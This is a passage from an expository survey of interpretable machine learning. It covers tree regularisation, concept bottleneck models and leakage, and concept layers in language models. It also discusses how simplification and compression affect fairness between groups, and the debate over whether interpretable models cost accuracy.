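If a decision tree applies two tests to 80% of patients and seven to the other 20%, its average path length is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3. Wu and colleagues preferred this measure to the number of nodes because a tree can have many branches for a few unusual patients and still be quick to use for everyone else.

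Training can't reduce the path length directly. It adjusts each weight according to how a small change in that weight affects the loss, and a small change usually leaves the tree, and so its path length, unchanged. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, smaller network to estimate the path length from the main network's weights. This estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so training can reduce it. They updated the estimator only once every 25 passes through the data, which added about 4% to the training time on a speech task.

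Their largest medical experiments used hourly records of 11,786 intensive care patients with sepsis and the histories of 53,236 patients with HIV. They compared tree-regularised networks with lasso- or ridge-penalised networks whose imitating trees were equally short. For sepsis, with paths of 2 to 10 tests, the tree-regularised networks had an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher. For predicting a dangerously low count of immune cells in HIV patients, with paths of 10 to 15 tests, their AUC was 0.03 to 0.15 higher. They were also more accurate than decision trees of the same length trained directly on the outcomes.

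A sepsis specialist found the tree for mechanical ventilation sensible because it used measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital was odder, giving some young patients with no organ failure a high risk and others with organ failure a low one. This prompted the researchers to ask what was missing from the records.

But the AUC figures are for the networks, which the trees only approximate. On the medical outcomes, tree and network agreed for 81% to 93% of test cases, and agreement was lowest for deaths in hospital. A doctor who worked through the tree for deaths in hospital by hand would get a different answer from the network for about one patient in five. The tree is still a post-hoc explanation, although the network's training made it a better one. Where a single tree fits badly, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo,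 2019) uses separate trees for groups of cases that people define in advance.

### Predicting concepts first

A concept bottleneck model has two stages. One network, g, predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and a second model, f, predicts the answer from those concepts alone, so that the prediction is f(g(x)). Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern networks. The builder can train the stages separately, or together by minimising

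prediction loss + λ × concept loss

In one of their tasks, the model graded arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Their second stage was a small neural network, but a weighted sum is enough to illustrate a correction. Suppose that

grade = 0.1 + 0.7 × narrowing + 0.5 × bone spurs

and that the first stage predicts 1 for narrowing and 2 for bone spurs. The grade is 0.1 + 0.7 + 1.0 = 1.8. A doctor sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes its value to 0. The grade falls to 0.8, and the doctor also learns that the spur accounted for more than half of the original prediction.

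The other task was to identify 200 species of birds from photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour.

| Model | X-rays, typical error in grade | Birds, share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Concept bottleneck, stages trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Concept bottleneck, stages trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |

Radiologists use these concepts to decide the grade, which may be why the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays. With a quarter of the training data, one version did as well as the ordinary network.

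Correcting two concepts per x-ray cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. However, no doctor took part. Koh and colleagues filled in the recorded values, and in the bird experiment they assumed that the person making the corrections never errs. Corrections also made the x-ray grades slightly worse when training had given the concepts too little weight.

The bottleneck also gave some protection against misleading backgrounds, without anyone having to mark them. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds, and the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. Many species have black wings, so the background is a poor guide to wing colour even when it is a perfect guide to species.

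### The cost of labels, and what the concepts detect

Someone has to label the concepts in every training case. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) avoided this by having the language model GPT-3 write statements about each category and using another model, CLIP, to score how well each statement matched an image. It reported accuracy similar to that of black-box models. However, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) notes that models without human labels still tend to perform worse than ordinary networks, and that general-purpose models may not know the concepts of a specialised field.

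Even with good labels, a network may predict a concept without using the part of the image that shows it. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied post-hoc explanations to such models and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the evidence for each concept came from the part of the picture that shows it. For six recent designs, the share was 26% to 40% on the bird photographs. With a different explanation method it was 53% to 68%, so the exact figures mean little. On Pascal-Part, a collection of pictures with labelled object parts, no method gave more than 10%.

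Another test in the same benchmark, which doesn't depend on explanation methods, uses artificial bird pictures in which one attribute differs from what is normal for the species. The models recognised the new attribute 28% to 34% of the time, which was worse than chance, although their concept accuracy on ordinary photographs was mostly about 95%. They seem to have memorised the list of concepts for each species. The bird data encourages this, because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same list, decided by majority vote.

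### Concept leakage

Suppose the first stage gives crows a 97% probability of black wings and ravens 93%. Both have black wings, but the second stage can use the difference in probability to tell them apart. The model's explanation for both birds will still be "black wings". Concept leakage is when predicted concepts carry information that the concepts themselves don't contain, as they do here. It doesn't reduce accuracy, so ordinary tests don't detect it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for it by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones. If the classifier trained on the predicted concepts is more accurate, those concepts contain leaked information.

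Alshami and colleagues use a score based on information theory. For a concept with true value c and predicted value ĉ, it is

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer y, and I is how much knowing the concept reduces it. A score of 0.05 means the predicted concept removes an extra 5% of the uncertainty. These quantities have to be estimated, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the stability of its measure depended on the classifier used to estimate it. A good score can also be misleading. Of the four designs in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), ECBM had almost no leakage, at 0.002 compared with 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, because it predicts the answer from the image without using its concepts.

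Rounding each concept to yes or no removes nearly all the leakage, because 97% and 93% both become "yes". Alshami and colleagues compared three designs that do this with three that keep continuous values:

| Data set | Ordinary network | Continuous concepts | Yes-or-no concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 73% | 70–74% | 72–73% |
| Pascal-Part | 89% | 80–83% | 52–70% |
| PartImageNet | 77% | 71–75% | 9–10% |

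PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 categories, and a classifier given every true concept got about 12% right. The continuous models got more than 70% right, so most of their accuracy on that data set must come from leaked information rather than the concepts as labelled.

Espinosa Zarlenga instead concludes from such cases that a useful model needs some leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 of the bird concepts, a bottleneck with very little leakage got 47.6% right, while a model with the same concepts and 500 additional unlabelled numbers got 73.3%. Models with unlabelled numbers often stop responding to corrections, because they can get the answer from those numbers. To prevent that, Espinosa Zarlenga added a term to the training loss that penalizes errors made when every concept is set to its true value. Corrections then improved the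 predictions. The model also shared an average of 4.3 of its five most influential inputs for each species with the low-leakage model, compared with 4.5 for two low-leakage models trained from different random starts.

This is good evidence that leakage is compatible with useful corrections. It is weaker support for the explanations, since the 22 concepts can't account for the 26 points of accuracy that came with the unlabelled numbers. That may not matter to a doctor who wants to fix a misread bone spur, but a lender who needs to know that a model ignores race can't learn this from the named concepts if 500 other numbers might encode race. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concerns about such shortcuts are legitimate, but treats them as a general problem with neural networks and doesn't try to answer them.

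### Concept layers in language models

The same design now exists in language models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs trained with a concept layer just before the step that chooses each word. An automated system labelled more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text with over 33,000 concepts. At each position the model's activations are split into

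known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The unknown concepts are directions that the model learned without labels from the training data. The last step is linear, so the score of each possible next word is the exact sum of the contributions from the three parts. If a word gets 3.0 from known concepts, 1.2 from unknown concepts and 0.4 from the remainder, its score is 4.6.

Madsen and colleagues took several measures against leakage. Early in training they often replaced the predicted concepts with the true labels, so that the rest of the model couldn't rely on hidden signals in the predictions. They also penalised overlap between known and unknown concepts, and randomly switched off the remainder. In the final model the two kinds of concepts together account for 89% of the word scores. In the example above they would account for 91%, but the labelled concepts alone would account for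 only 65%. The overlap between known and unknown concepts nearly doubled, from 1.5 to 2.9 on their measure, when they trained the model to follow instructions. None of their four interpretability metrics tests for leakage inside the known concepts the way the image studies do.

On seven benchmarks the base model averaged 51.6%, while six older open models of similar size ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%, with a mean of 57.8%. The version that follows instructions fell further behind, averaging 33.6% on six benchmarks against a mean of 45.4% for five others. The other base models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so these gaps can't be attributed to the concept layer alone. Guide Labs measured the layer's effect more directly in smaller experiments, by training the same designs with and without it. Across a thousandfold range of computing power, it found that the layer reduced performance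 slightly and that the reduction did not grow with scale.

Changing a concept in Steerling is the counterpart of the doctor's correction, but it lowers the quality of the writing more than prompting does. Madsen and colleagues had a language model grade the resulting text from 0 to 2 on how much the concept appeared and on writing quality. After the main training run, strengthening a concept directly scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality, while asking for it in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. Extra training raised the scores for direct changes to 1.25 and 1.06.

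Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to correct Steerling's mistakes on medical cases by replacing its predicted concept values. They report in their subtitle that the methods they tested "cannot correct language model errors". Steerling's concepts may have been too general for the task. Basu and colleagues describe them as medical, but Guide Labs drew them from web pages, code, mathematics and academic writing.

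The layer's position may also matter. It comes after nearly all the computation, so it can show which concepts made a word more likely but not how the earlier layers computed those concepts. For this reason, Yang (2026) argues in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* that a language model needs readable checkpoints at several stages. The paper contains no experiments, and Yang lists the lack of a general-purpose vocabulary for such checkpoints as an unsolved problem.

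## What simplification does to fairness between groups, since 2018

People want readable models partly so they can check them for bias, but simplifying a model also changes whom it selects. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) proved that, under certain assumptions, for any simple rule there is a more complex one that is both more accurate and fairer, selecting better candidates and more people from the disadvantaged group.

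### Grouping unlike people together

Kleinberg and Mullainathan model a college, employer or lender that admits a fixed share of its applicants. Each applicant has a list of yes-or-no features and belongs to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group. A simple rule sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the rest. It gives everyone in a cell the cell's average value and admits the cells with the highest averages first. Short decision trees and rules that drop a feature both work this way. They judge a rule by its efficiency, which is the average true value of the people it admits, and its equity, which is the share of those people from the disadvantaged group.

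The proofs need three assumptions:

- Two applicants with the same features have the same true value, whichever group they belong to.
- The better a combination of features, the higher the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants who have it.
- No two different sets of applicants have exactly the same average value by coincidence, so every feature matters at least a little.

The first theorem shows that for every simple rule that puts people of different value in the same cell, another rule is at least as efficient and equitable at every admission rate, and strictly better on both measures at some rate. The second theorem shows that if a rule ignores group membership and puts people of different value in the same cell, adding group membership to it raises efficiency and lowers equity. Group membership would have added nothing if all the features had been available.

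Suppose a college has 100 applicants from each group, and their chance of graduating depends on their grades and the quality of their essay.

| Grades, essay | Chance of graduating | Advantaged | Disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, strong | 90% | 48 | 16 |
| High, weak | 60% | 32 | 24 |
| Low, strong | 50% | 12 | 24 |
| Low, weak | 20% | 8 | 36 |

To save time, the college stops reading essays. It can no longer tell apart the 120 applicants with high grades, so it fills its 60 places from them at random. On average, 76% of the students it admits will graduate, and 20 of the 60 will be disadvantaged.

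The college could do better on both measures by reading only the essays of disadvantaged applicants with high grades. It would then admit the 16 with strong essays and fill the other 44 places at random from the remaining 104 applicants with high grades. The first theorem guarantees this kind of improvement.

Under the second theorem, simplification can also give a decision-maker a reason to favor the advantaged group. Among applicants with high grades, 78% of the advantaged and 72% of the disadvantaged would graduate, because a larger share of the advantaged have strong essays. A college that doesn't read essays and cares only about graduation would therefore fill all 60 places with advantaged applicants.

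| What the college uses | Graduation rate | Disadvantaged students admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | 76% | 20 |
| Grades, plus some disadvantaged applicants' essays | 78% | 26 |
| Grades and group | 78% | 0 |
| Grades and everyone's essays | 90% | 15 |

In the last row, reading everyone's essays produces by far the best graduation rate but admits fewer disadvantaged students than using grades alone. The first theorem does not show that the full model is fairer than the simple one, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's own example includes a similar reversal. The rule that improves on both measures treats the two groups differently. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that this is often standard practice when the disadvantage is geographic or educational, but the law may forbid it when the groups are races.

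As real-world evidence for the second theorem, they cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking applicants about criminal records. The racial gap in callbacks grew after the laws took effect, possibly because employers who could no longer see the records used race as a substitute.

### When simplicity and fairness do not conflict

The theorems assume that the college knows the true average of every cell. In practice, it has to estimate the averages from past students. If 90% of students with a certain combination of features graduate, an estimate based on 16 past students has a standard error of 7.5 percentage points, and one based on four has a standard error of 15. Small groups have the fewest past students, so a very detailed model can be least reliable for them, and pooling them with similar people may give better predictions.

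Dropping a feature that is pure noise costs nothing in efficiency or equity, and it may reduce overfitting. The third assumption excludes this case.

The first assumption fails if a feature means different things in different groups. Suppose the essay markers reward expensive coaching, so that disadvantaged students with "weak" essays graduate as often as advantaged students with "strong" ones. Dropping the essays could then make the college's choices better and fairer. Something similar can happen with proxies, which are features that reveal a person's group. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, a postcode may predict arrests without predicting crimes. Dropping it will lower the measured accuracy of a model like the COMPAS rival, even if the model then predicts crimes better.

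The theorems also apply only to pooling. A monotonic constraint or an additive model can still give every applicant a different score, so its effect on fairness doesn't follow from either theorem.

Dropping a feature to simplify a model makes it less fair when the feature is informative, is measured equally well in both groups, and gives strong applicants from the disadvantaged group a way to stand out. Builders can look for this by testing the model with and without the feature on held-out cases and comparing each group's errors, but this won't help if the recorded outcomes are biased.

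### Building fairness into training

Builders can also target the gap between groups directly. One way is to add a penalty to the loss:

loss(f) + λ × |rate₁ − rate₂|

Statistical parity compares each group's share of positive predictions, and equal opportunity compares that share only among people with the advantaged outcome. A constraint limits the gap between groups, for example to five percentage points, instead of penalizing it, and the model is trained to be as accurate as possible within that limit. The share of positive predictions changes in jumps as people cross the cut-off, so most training methods use a smooth substitute, such as the average predicted probability. A model can give two groups the same average and still approve them at different rates.

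Reweighting changes the importance of the training cases instead. Each case gets the weight

(share of cases in the group × share of cases with the outcome) / share of cases with both

For the 6,150 black and white defendants in ProPublica's table, this gives a weight of 0.91 to black defendants who were rearrested and 1.10 to those who were not. White defendants get a weight of 1.18 if they were rearrested and 0.88 if they were not. Both groups then have a weighted rearrest rate of 46.6%, so race by itself no longer predicts the outcome in the training data. The model's predictions may still differ by race, because other features also differ by race.

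A third method leaves the model unchanged and gives each group its own cut-off, as Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed for equal opportunity. A court could treat COMPAS scores of 5 or more as higher risk for white defendants and set a higher cut-off for black defendants, bringing both false positive rates to roughly 23%. The court could then treat two people with the same score differently because of their race. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) explains that American law has a separate doctrine, disparate treatment, for decision-makers who discriminate intentionally or explicitly consider a protected characteristic. Penalties and reweighting use race in training but don't need it when the model makes a decision.

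Builders have to choose a fairness measure whichever method they use. As the COMPAS figures showed, an imperfect model can't satisfy all the common measures when the groups have different rates of the outcome.

Deleting race from the data is simpler than any of these methods, but it leaves proxies for race in place. If the remaining features predict race well, a flexible model can reproduce most of what it would have done with race included. Something similar may have happened in the additive model of the Broward County data that showed almost no effect of race.

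Deleting a group feature can also make errors worse. Suppose 80% of people with a certain criminal record are men, and 50% of these men and 30% of the women reoffend. A model that can't use sex predicts a 46% risk for everyone with that record, which overstates the women's risk by 16 points. The same can happen with race if a feature predicts the outcome differently in different racial groups. For the college that reads no essays, though, deleting group membership raises the number of disadvantaged students admitted from none to 20. Measuring the gaps between groups also requires a record of each person's group.

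### How much choice a small model leaves

Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, determine whether a small, accurate and fair model exists, without listing all the near-best models. They first find the lowest error that any model of a given type can achieve on the training data. They then use an optimisation program to find the largest possible gap between the groups in each direction, subject to limits on the model's size and error. The program proves that no model within those limits has a more extreme gap.

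They applied this to SLIM-type whole-number scores and to decision diagrams, using the COMPAS data, American census records on income, and the Taiwanese credit card data. For each data set they drew five random samples of 500 people. They defined the error margin as a share of the gap in error between the best model and always guessing the more common outcome. If those errors are 20% and 24%, a 5% margin allows an error of 20.2% and a 20% margin allows 20.8%.

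The table shows the results for the credit card data. Each entry is the range of possible gaps, in percentage points, averaged over the five samples. Negative numbers mean the model predicts default more often for women than for men.

| Type and maximum size | 1% margin | 10% margin | 20% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with 15 weights | −16.0 to 5.9 | −21.5 to 12.0 | −23.6 to 13.7 |
| Score with 9 weights | no such model | −12.4 to −0.9 | −17.6 to 5.3 |
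| Diagram with 4 tests | −27.2 to 18.1 | −29.2 to 20.2 | −31.2 to 21.5 |

With 15 weights, a builder can choose between scores of nearly equal accuracy that differ by more than 20 points in how they treat men and women. With nine weights, the builder has much less choice. The diagrams offer the most choice, but each of their tests is a weighted sum of many features, so a diagram with four tests is harder to read than either kind of score.

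Langlade and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that, with nine weights and a 10% margin, discrimination against women is "certifiably inevitable" on these data. The upper end of the range averages −0.9 points across the five samples, with a standard deviation of 10.8 points. Five numbers that are all zero or below can't average −0.9 and vary that much, so a score that predicted default more often for men must have been possible in at least one sample.

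The size limit mattered more on the COMPAS data. With five weights and a 20% margin, even the most favourable score predicted reoffending for African-American defendants 18.7 points more often than for everyone else, on average. No score with fewer than 14 weights came within the 1% margin. On the census data, every score within the 20% margin that had fewer than 20 weights predicted a high income more often for men. By the equal opportunity measure, however, some of these scores favoured women, so whether simplicity conflicts with fairness can depend on how fairness is measured.

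All these gaps are for the 500 people in the training data. If each group has 250 people and the model flags a fifth of them, the gap has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. A search for the most extreme gap will pick up chance differences, so a model that looks perfectly fair in training may not be fair to new applicants.

### The less discriminatory alternative

The amount of choice among models matters in American law on employment, lending and housing. As Laufer and colleagues described it in December 2024, a disparate impact case has three steps. In a lending case, a rejected applicant first shows that the lender's model approves one group less often. The lender can reply that the model serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting defaults. The applicant can still win by presenting a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves the need equally well with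 a smaller gap between groups.

A lender has a stronger defence if every model within the error margin favours the same group, but whether they all do depends on which models are considered. On the credit card data, a lender limited to nine weights might be able to make this argument on some samples, whereas the diagrams always included some models that favoured men and some that favoured women.

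In *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues found that picking an accurate model at random gives much less fair results than searching for the fairest one. Their set of accurate models, called a Rashomon set, includes every way of assigning yes or no to the people in the data that is accurate enough. Some of these assignments may be ones that no training method would produce, so a real search may find less improvement than their figures suggest. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black and colleagues argue that companies in fields such as housing, employment and credit should have to make a reasonable search, instead of leaving it to the people they reject.

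Laufer and colleagues show why courts can't judge an alternative model only by its measured accuracy and the gap between groups. An applicant's lawyer could propose a "model" that approves exactly the people in the old data who repaid and everyone in the new data. It would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap on the new data, but would be useless for lending. They suggest that courts ask whether an alternative is reasonable, partly by comparing its complexity with that of the original model. A simple alternative makes a stronger case for fairness because its good results are less likely to come from overfitting. They also prove that finding the fairest model is computationally hard in general, but argue that this is unlikely to prevent useful searches. In some of their tests, generating random variations of a model reduced the gap on new data without making the model perform worse.

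### Smaller neural networks and rare groups

Engineers compress neural networks so that they need less memory and computation to run. Pruning removes weights or whole layers, and quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Neither method makes a network interpretable, but both could damage what it has learned about rare cases while barely changing its average accuracy.

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training data and blond women 14%. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. Hooker and colleagues emphasise that the false positive rate rose by 50% for men and 6% for women. These are relative increases, and the underlying rates give a more mixed picture:

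| Error | Men, before and after | Women, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Calls other hair blond | 0.9%, 1.4% | 4.1%, 4.4% |
| Misses blond hair | 62.7%, 67.9% | 19.1%, 26.8% |

The full network already missed most blond men. Pruning made it miss more of them, but the increase was larger for blond women. The experiment therefore shows that average accuracy can hide large changes, but not that the rarest group always suffers most. Its method for auditing without group labels may be more useful. The method examines the images on which the pruned and full networks usually disagree. These images include a disproportionate number of people with rare attributes, and even the full networks classified only about half of the images correctly.

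*Prune Responsibly* (2020) also reports that, as pruning increased, image models' accuracy fell more for rare and complex categories than for others. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), Iofinova and colleagues found a clear increase in bias for some protected attributes, but only after removing 95% to 99.5% of the weights.

The clearest recent case is in speech recognition. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) removed layers two at a time from the part of a system that processes sound, and retrained the part that connects it to a language model. On recordings of American speakers, removing the first two layers of the largest version reduced the overall word error rate from 21.6% to 21.1%, but raised it for Black speakers from 27.2% to 28.1%. Removing eight layers widened the gap between Black and Asian speakers from 13.5 to 24.5 percentage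 points. The ratio between their error rates fell slightly, from 1.99 to 1.92, because both rates had risen sharply.

The widening over eight layers is more convincing than the change after two, because Kolluri and colleagues trained each version only once, and a different random start might have removed a difference of 0.9 points. In another collection of English recordings, the gap between speakers with Indian or other South Asian accents and those with American accents grew from 4.7 to 7.0 points, while the ratio stayed about the same.

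In tests on language models, simplification has not consistently made fairness between groups better or worse. *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that compression hardly changed average bias, while bias against particular groups rose or fell without a clear pattern. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi and colleagues, 2025) reports that quantization mostly left the gaps between groups unchanged, although some measures of fairness in generated text got worse.

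*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026), the largest of these tests, helps to explain the mixed results. It compared ten models with 50 quantized versions on 13 sets of questions. On sets where the average bias score did not change significantly, up to 21% of answers still switched between biased and unbiased, because the switches went both ways. Answers the original model was unsure about switched most often. In one quantized model, biased answers about short people fell by 14.1%, and in another, biased answers about men rose by 18.6%. Larger models were no more stable, but storing weights in 8 bits significantly changed about 2% of the bias scores, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods.

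*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether compressing language models reduces their accuracy on rare facts first. On one set of questions, the models remained most accurate on common facts, but almost every method that left them usable caused a larger proportional loss on common facts than on rare ones. The pattern was less consistent on a second set. Average scores also hid changes in bias. Under one 3-bit method, a model's preference for stereotyped answers rose by about 6 points for men and fell by about 4 for women, while the overall score barely changed.

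## Whether simpler models lose accuracy or help people, the dispute since 2019

Making a model simpler can reduce its accuracy a lot or not at all. Monotonic constraints barely affected boosted trees on American consumer loans but lowered their AUC by 2–3% on Polish bankruptcies. Most researchers long assumed that some loss was normal, and that getting the best predictions meant giving up on understanding how a model made them. Since 2019, researchers have disputed both that assumption and the belief that people make better decisions with a model they can understand.

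### The older view

Breiman set out the older view in 2001, in an article on what he called the two cultures of statistics. One culture starts from a simple formula for how the data arose and estimates its parameters, while the other treats the process as unknown and judges a model by how well it predicts. Breiman, who had just developed random forests, sided with the second. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction, and random forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability. He thought people usually had to choose between the two, and should put accuracy first and then look for ways to get information out of the model. The same article introduced the Rashomon effect, which his opponents later used to argue against this conclusion.

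In 2016 the American defence research agency DARPA included a chart of the trade-off between accuracy and explainability in its announcement of a research programme on explainable AI. The chart shows deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable method, decision trees as the least accurate and most explainable, and other methods in between.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, called the trade-off a myth. A revised version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. She pointed out that DARPA's chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. Comparing CART, from 1984, with a neural network from 2018 could produce a real chart of the same shape, as could removing parts of a complex model until it got worse, but neither would reveal much about the choice a builder faces.

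Her claim is narrower than the word "myth" suggests, because it concerns data whose features have a meaning, such as age or number of earlier offences. She argues that logistic regression and rule lists often predict about as well as boosted trees and neural networks on such data, if it has been prepared carefully. She accepts that deep learning brought large gains in computer vision, and that some high-stakes problem might require a black box, though she had not come across such a problem.

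Rudin also objects that the chart assumes a fixed data set. In a real project, people fit a model, notice something odd, correct the data or invent a better feature, and fit the model again. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from repair tickets, inspection reports and cable records going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought much larger improvements, and the most accurate final models were sparse. Similarly, the pneumonia model's oddly flat heart-rate graph revealed that someone had recorded every normal heart rate as 0.

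This is probably her best argument, but there is little evidence for it. Nobody gave a second team the same New York records, a black-box model and diagnostic tools to see whether they would find the same errors.

The rest of Rudin's case is about post-hoc explanations. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, so any explanation used alongside the black box must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which those are. Even an explanation that reproduces every prediction may not reach them the way the model does. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. An explanation model might imitate it well with a rule based on race, and a judge would then hear that the prediction was due to race when the model had never used it. Rudin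 suggests calling such methods summaries of predictions rather than explanations.

Rudin also argues that people who can't trust the explanation can't trust the model either. That doesn't follow, because a lender can check that a model predicts defaults well on held-out loans without any explanation of how it does so. But the check won't show whether the model depends on something that will change. Rudin cites a network for reading x-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on some images. Hospitals use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word is informative in one hospital and may not be in the next. Using it would have improved the network's score on a test with x-rays from the same hospital.

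Readable models also make it easier to account for facts that are not in the data. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and many may not know that they should. With a point score, a judge could see that the score leaves out the current charge. Typing errors in a defendant's details would also be easier to catch. Rudin thinks black boxes persist partly because a company can bill for each prediction from a secret formula but not for a rule that fits on a card. She adds that, judging by its documentation, COMPAS itself would be interpretable if its maker published it.

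### Why one of many good models may be simple

Rudin's examples show that simple, accurate models sometimes exist. Semenova, Rudin and Parr, in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, the 2022 successor to their paper on Rashomon curves, tried to explain when they should. Their measure is the Rashomon ratio, the share of all models in a class that belong to the Rashomon set:

Rashomon ratio = models within ε of the best / all models in the class

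For classes with infinitely many models, the ratio uses volumes instead of counts. It depends on both the class and the data, whereas most older complexity measures either ignore the data or describe a single model.

Suppose a class contains a million decision trees, and 10,000 of them are within one percentage point of the best tree's accuracy. These 10,000 are the Rashomon set, and the Rashomon ratio is 1%. If 500 of the million trees are small enough to read, and small trees are as likely to be accurate as any others, about five of them should be in the set, with only a 0.7% chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) that none are. But small trees may be less likely to be accurate. If the outcome depends on a combination of features that no small tree can express, none of the 500 will be in the set, however large the set is.

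A proof therefore needs an assumption about where the simple models lie. Semenova and colleagues take theirs from approximation theory, the study of how well one kind of function can imitate another. The core of the reasoning is short. Suppose some simple model's predictions never differ from those of the best complex model by more than δ, and a change in a prediction changes the loss by at most K times as much. Then

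loss(simple model) ≤ loss(best complex model) + Kδ

and if Kδ is no larger than ε, the simple model belongs to the Rashomon set. For squared error on probabilities, K is 2, so a simple model that stays within 0.01 of the complex one loses at most 0.02.

The simple model also comes with a better guarantee on new cases. With N models in a class and n training cases, a standard result in statistics says that, with 95% probability, no model's training error differs from its true error by more than

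√(ln(40N) / 2n)

With 6,000 cases and a million models, the bound on the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new cases is 3.8 percentage points. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ models, the number that a thousand yes-or-no settings can describe, it is 24 points. If the small class contains a model about as good as the best in the large one, a builder who searches only the small class loses almost no accuracy and can rely much more on the training results.

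These results are proved under the stated assumptions, and Semenova and colleagues hypothesize that real data sets usually meet them. Nobody can inspect the true Rashomon set, because it depends on the expected loss on all future cases. In their experiments, on data sets where the measured Rashomon set was large, most algorithms performed similarly and simple, accurate models existed. They therefore recommend trying several algorithms and treating similar results as a sign that a simple model is worth looking for. Similar results can mislead, though, because the algorithms might all have missed the same pattern.

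The ratio also depends on which models the class includes. Adding nine million useless trees to the million in the example would cut the ratio from 1% to 0.1% without removing any good models, so ratios for different classes are hard to compare.

Noise may explain why the set of near-best models is so often large. Semenova and colleagues showed that noise in the outcomes or the features could enlarge the set, and in 2023 Semenova, Rudin and two co-authors described how this might happen. In their account, random errors in the outcomes make complex models overfit more. Model builders notice this in cross-validation and move to a simpler, smaller class, such as shallower trees, where a larger share of the models is close to the best. This account fits predictions about people, such as whether someone will be arrested again, which depends on chance events and on police decisions that no court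 file records. That may be why a list of three rules could match COMPAS. The account does not imply that simple models will do well on tasks with little noise, such as naming the object in a clear photograph.

### Comparisons on many data sets

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested the older view directly by comparing seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 public data sets. Their search for good settings took 68,500 runs, or about 245 for each model on each data set. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. A strict trade-off would mean that only black boxes can be accurate. A few additive models that match the black boxes are enough to refute that claim, but additive models could still be slightly less accurate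 on average.

A systematic review, *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), pooled published comparisons on real tabular data and found no significant average difference on any of three measures. Most of the networks in those studies were of the simplest kind, and the review found few comparisons with newer designs. However, Obster found that more interpretable algorithms tended to predict less well in data on bicycle traffic in four cities. Bicycle data may be an unfavourable case for simple models, because the effect of the hour depends heavily on whether it is a working day.

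The most informative comparison is *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark that was not designed to settle this dispute. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues examined 1,053 data sets used in earlier studies and kept only 51, rejecting the others for reasons such as duplication, doubtful quality or the lack of a real prediction task. They then ran 16 kinds of model, including the explainable boosting machine (EBM), most with 200 random combinations of settings as well as the default.

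They rated the models with the Elo system from chess, which depends on how often each one beats the others. A model that trails another by d points should beat it on a share of data sets equal to 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)). They also measured how much lower the error would be, on average, if the user switched to the best model for each data set. These are the results for each method's strongest version, which combines several settings:

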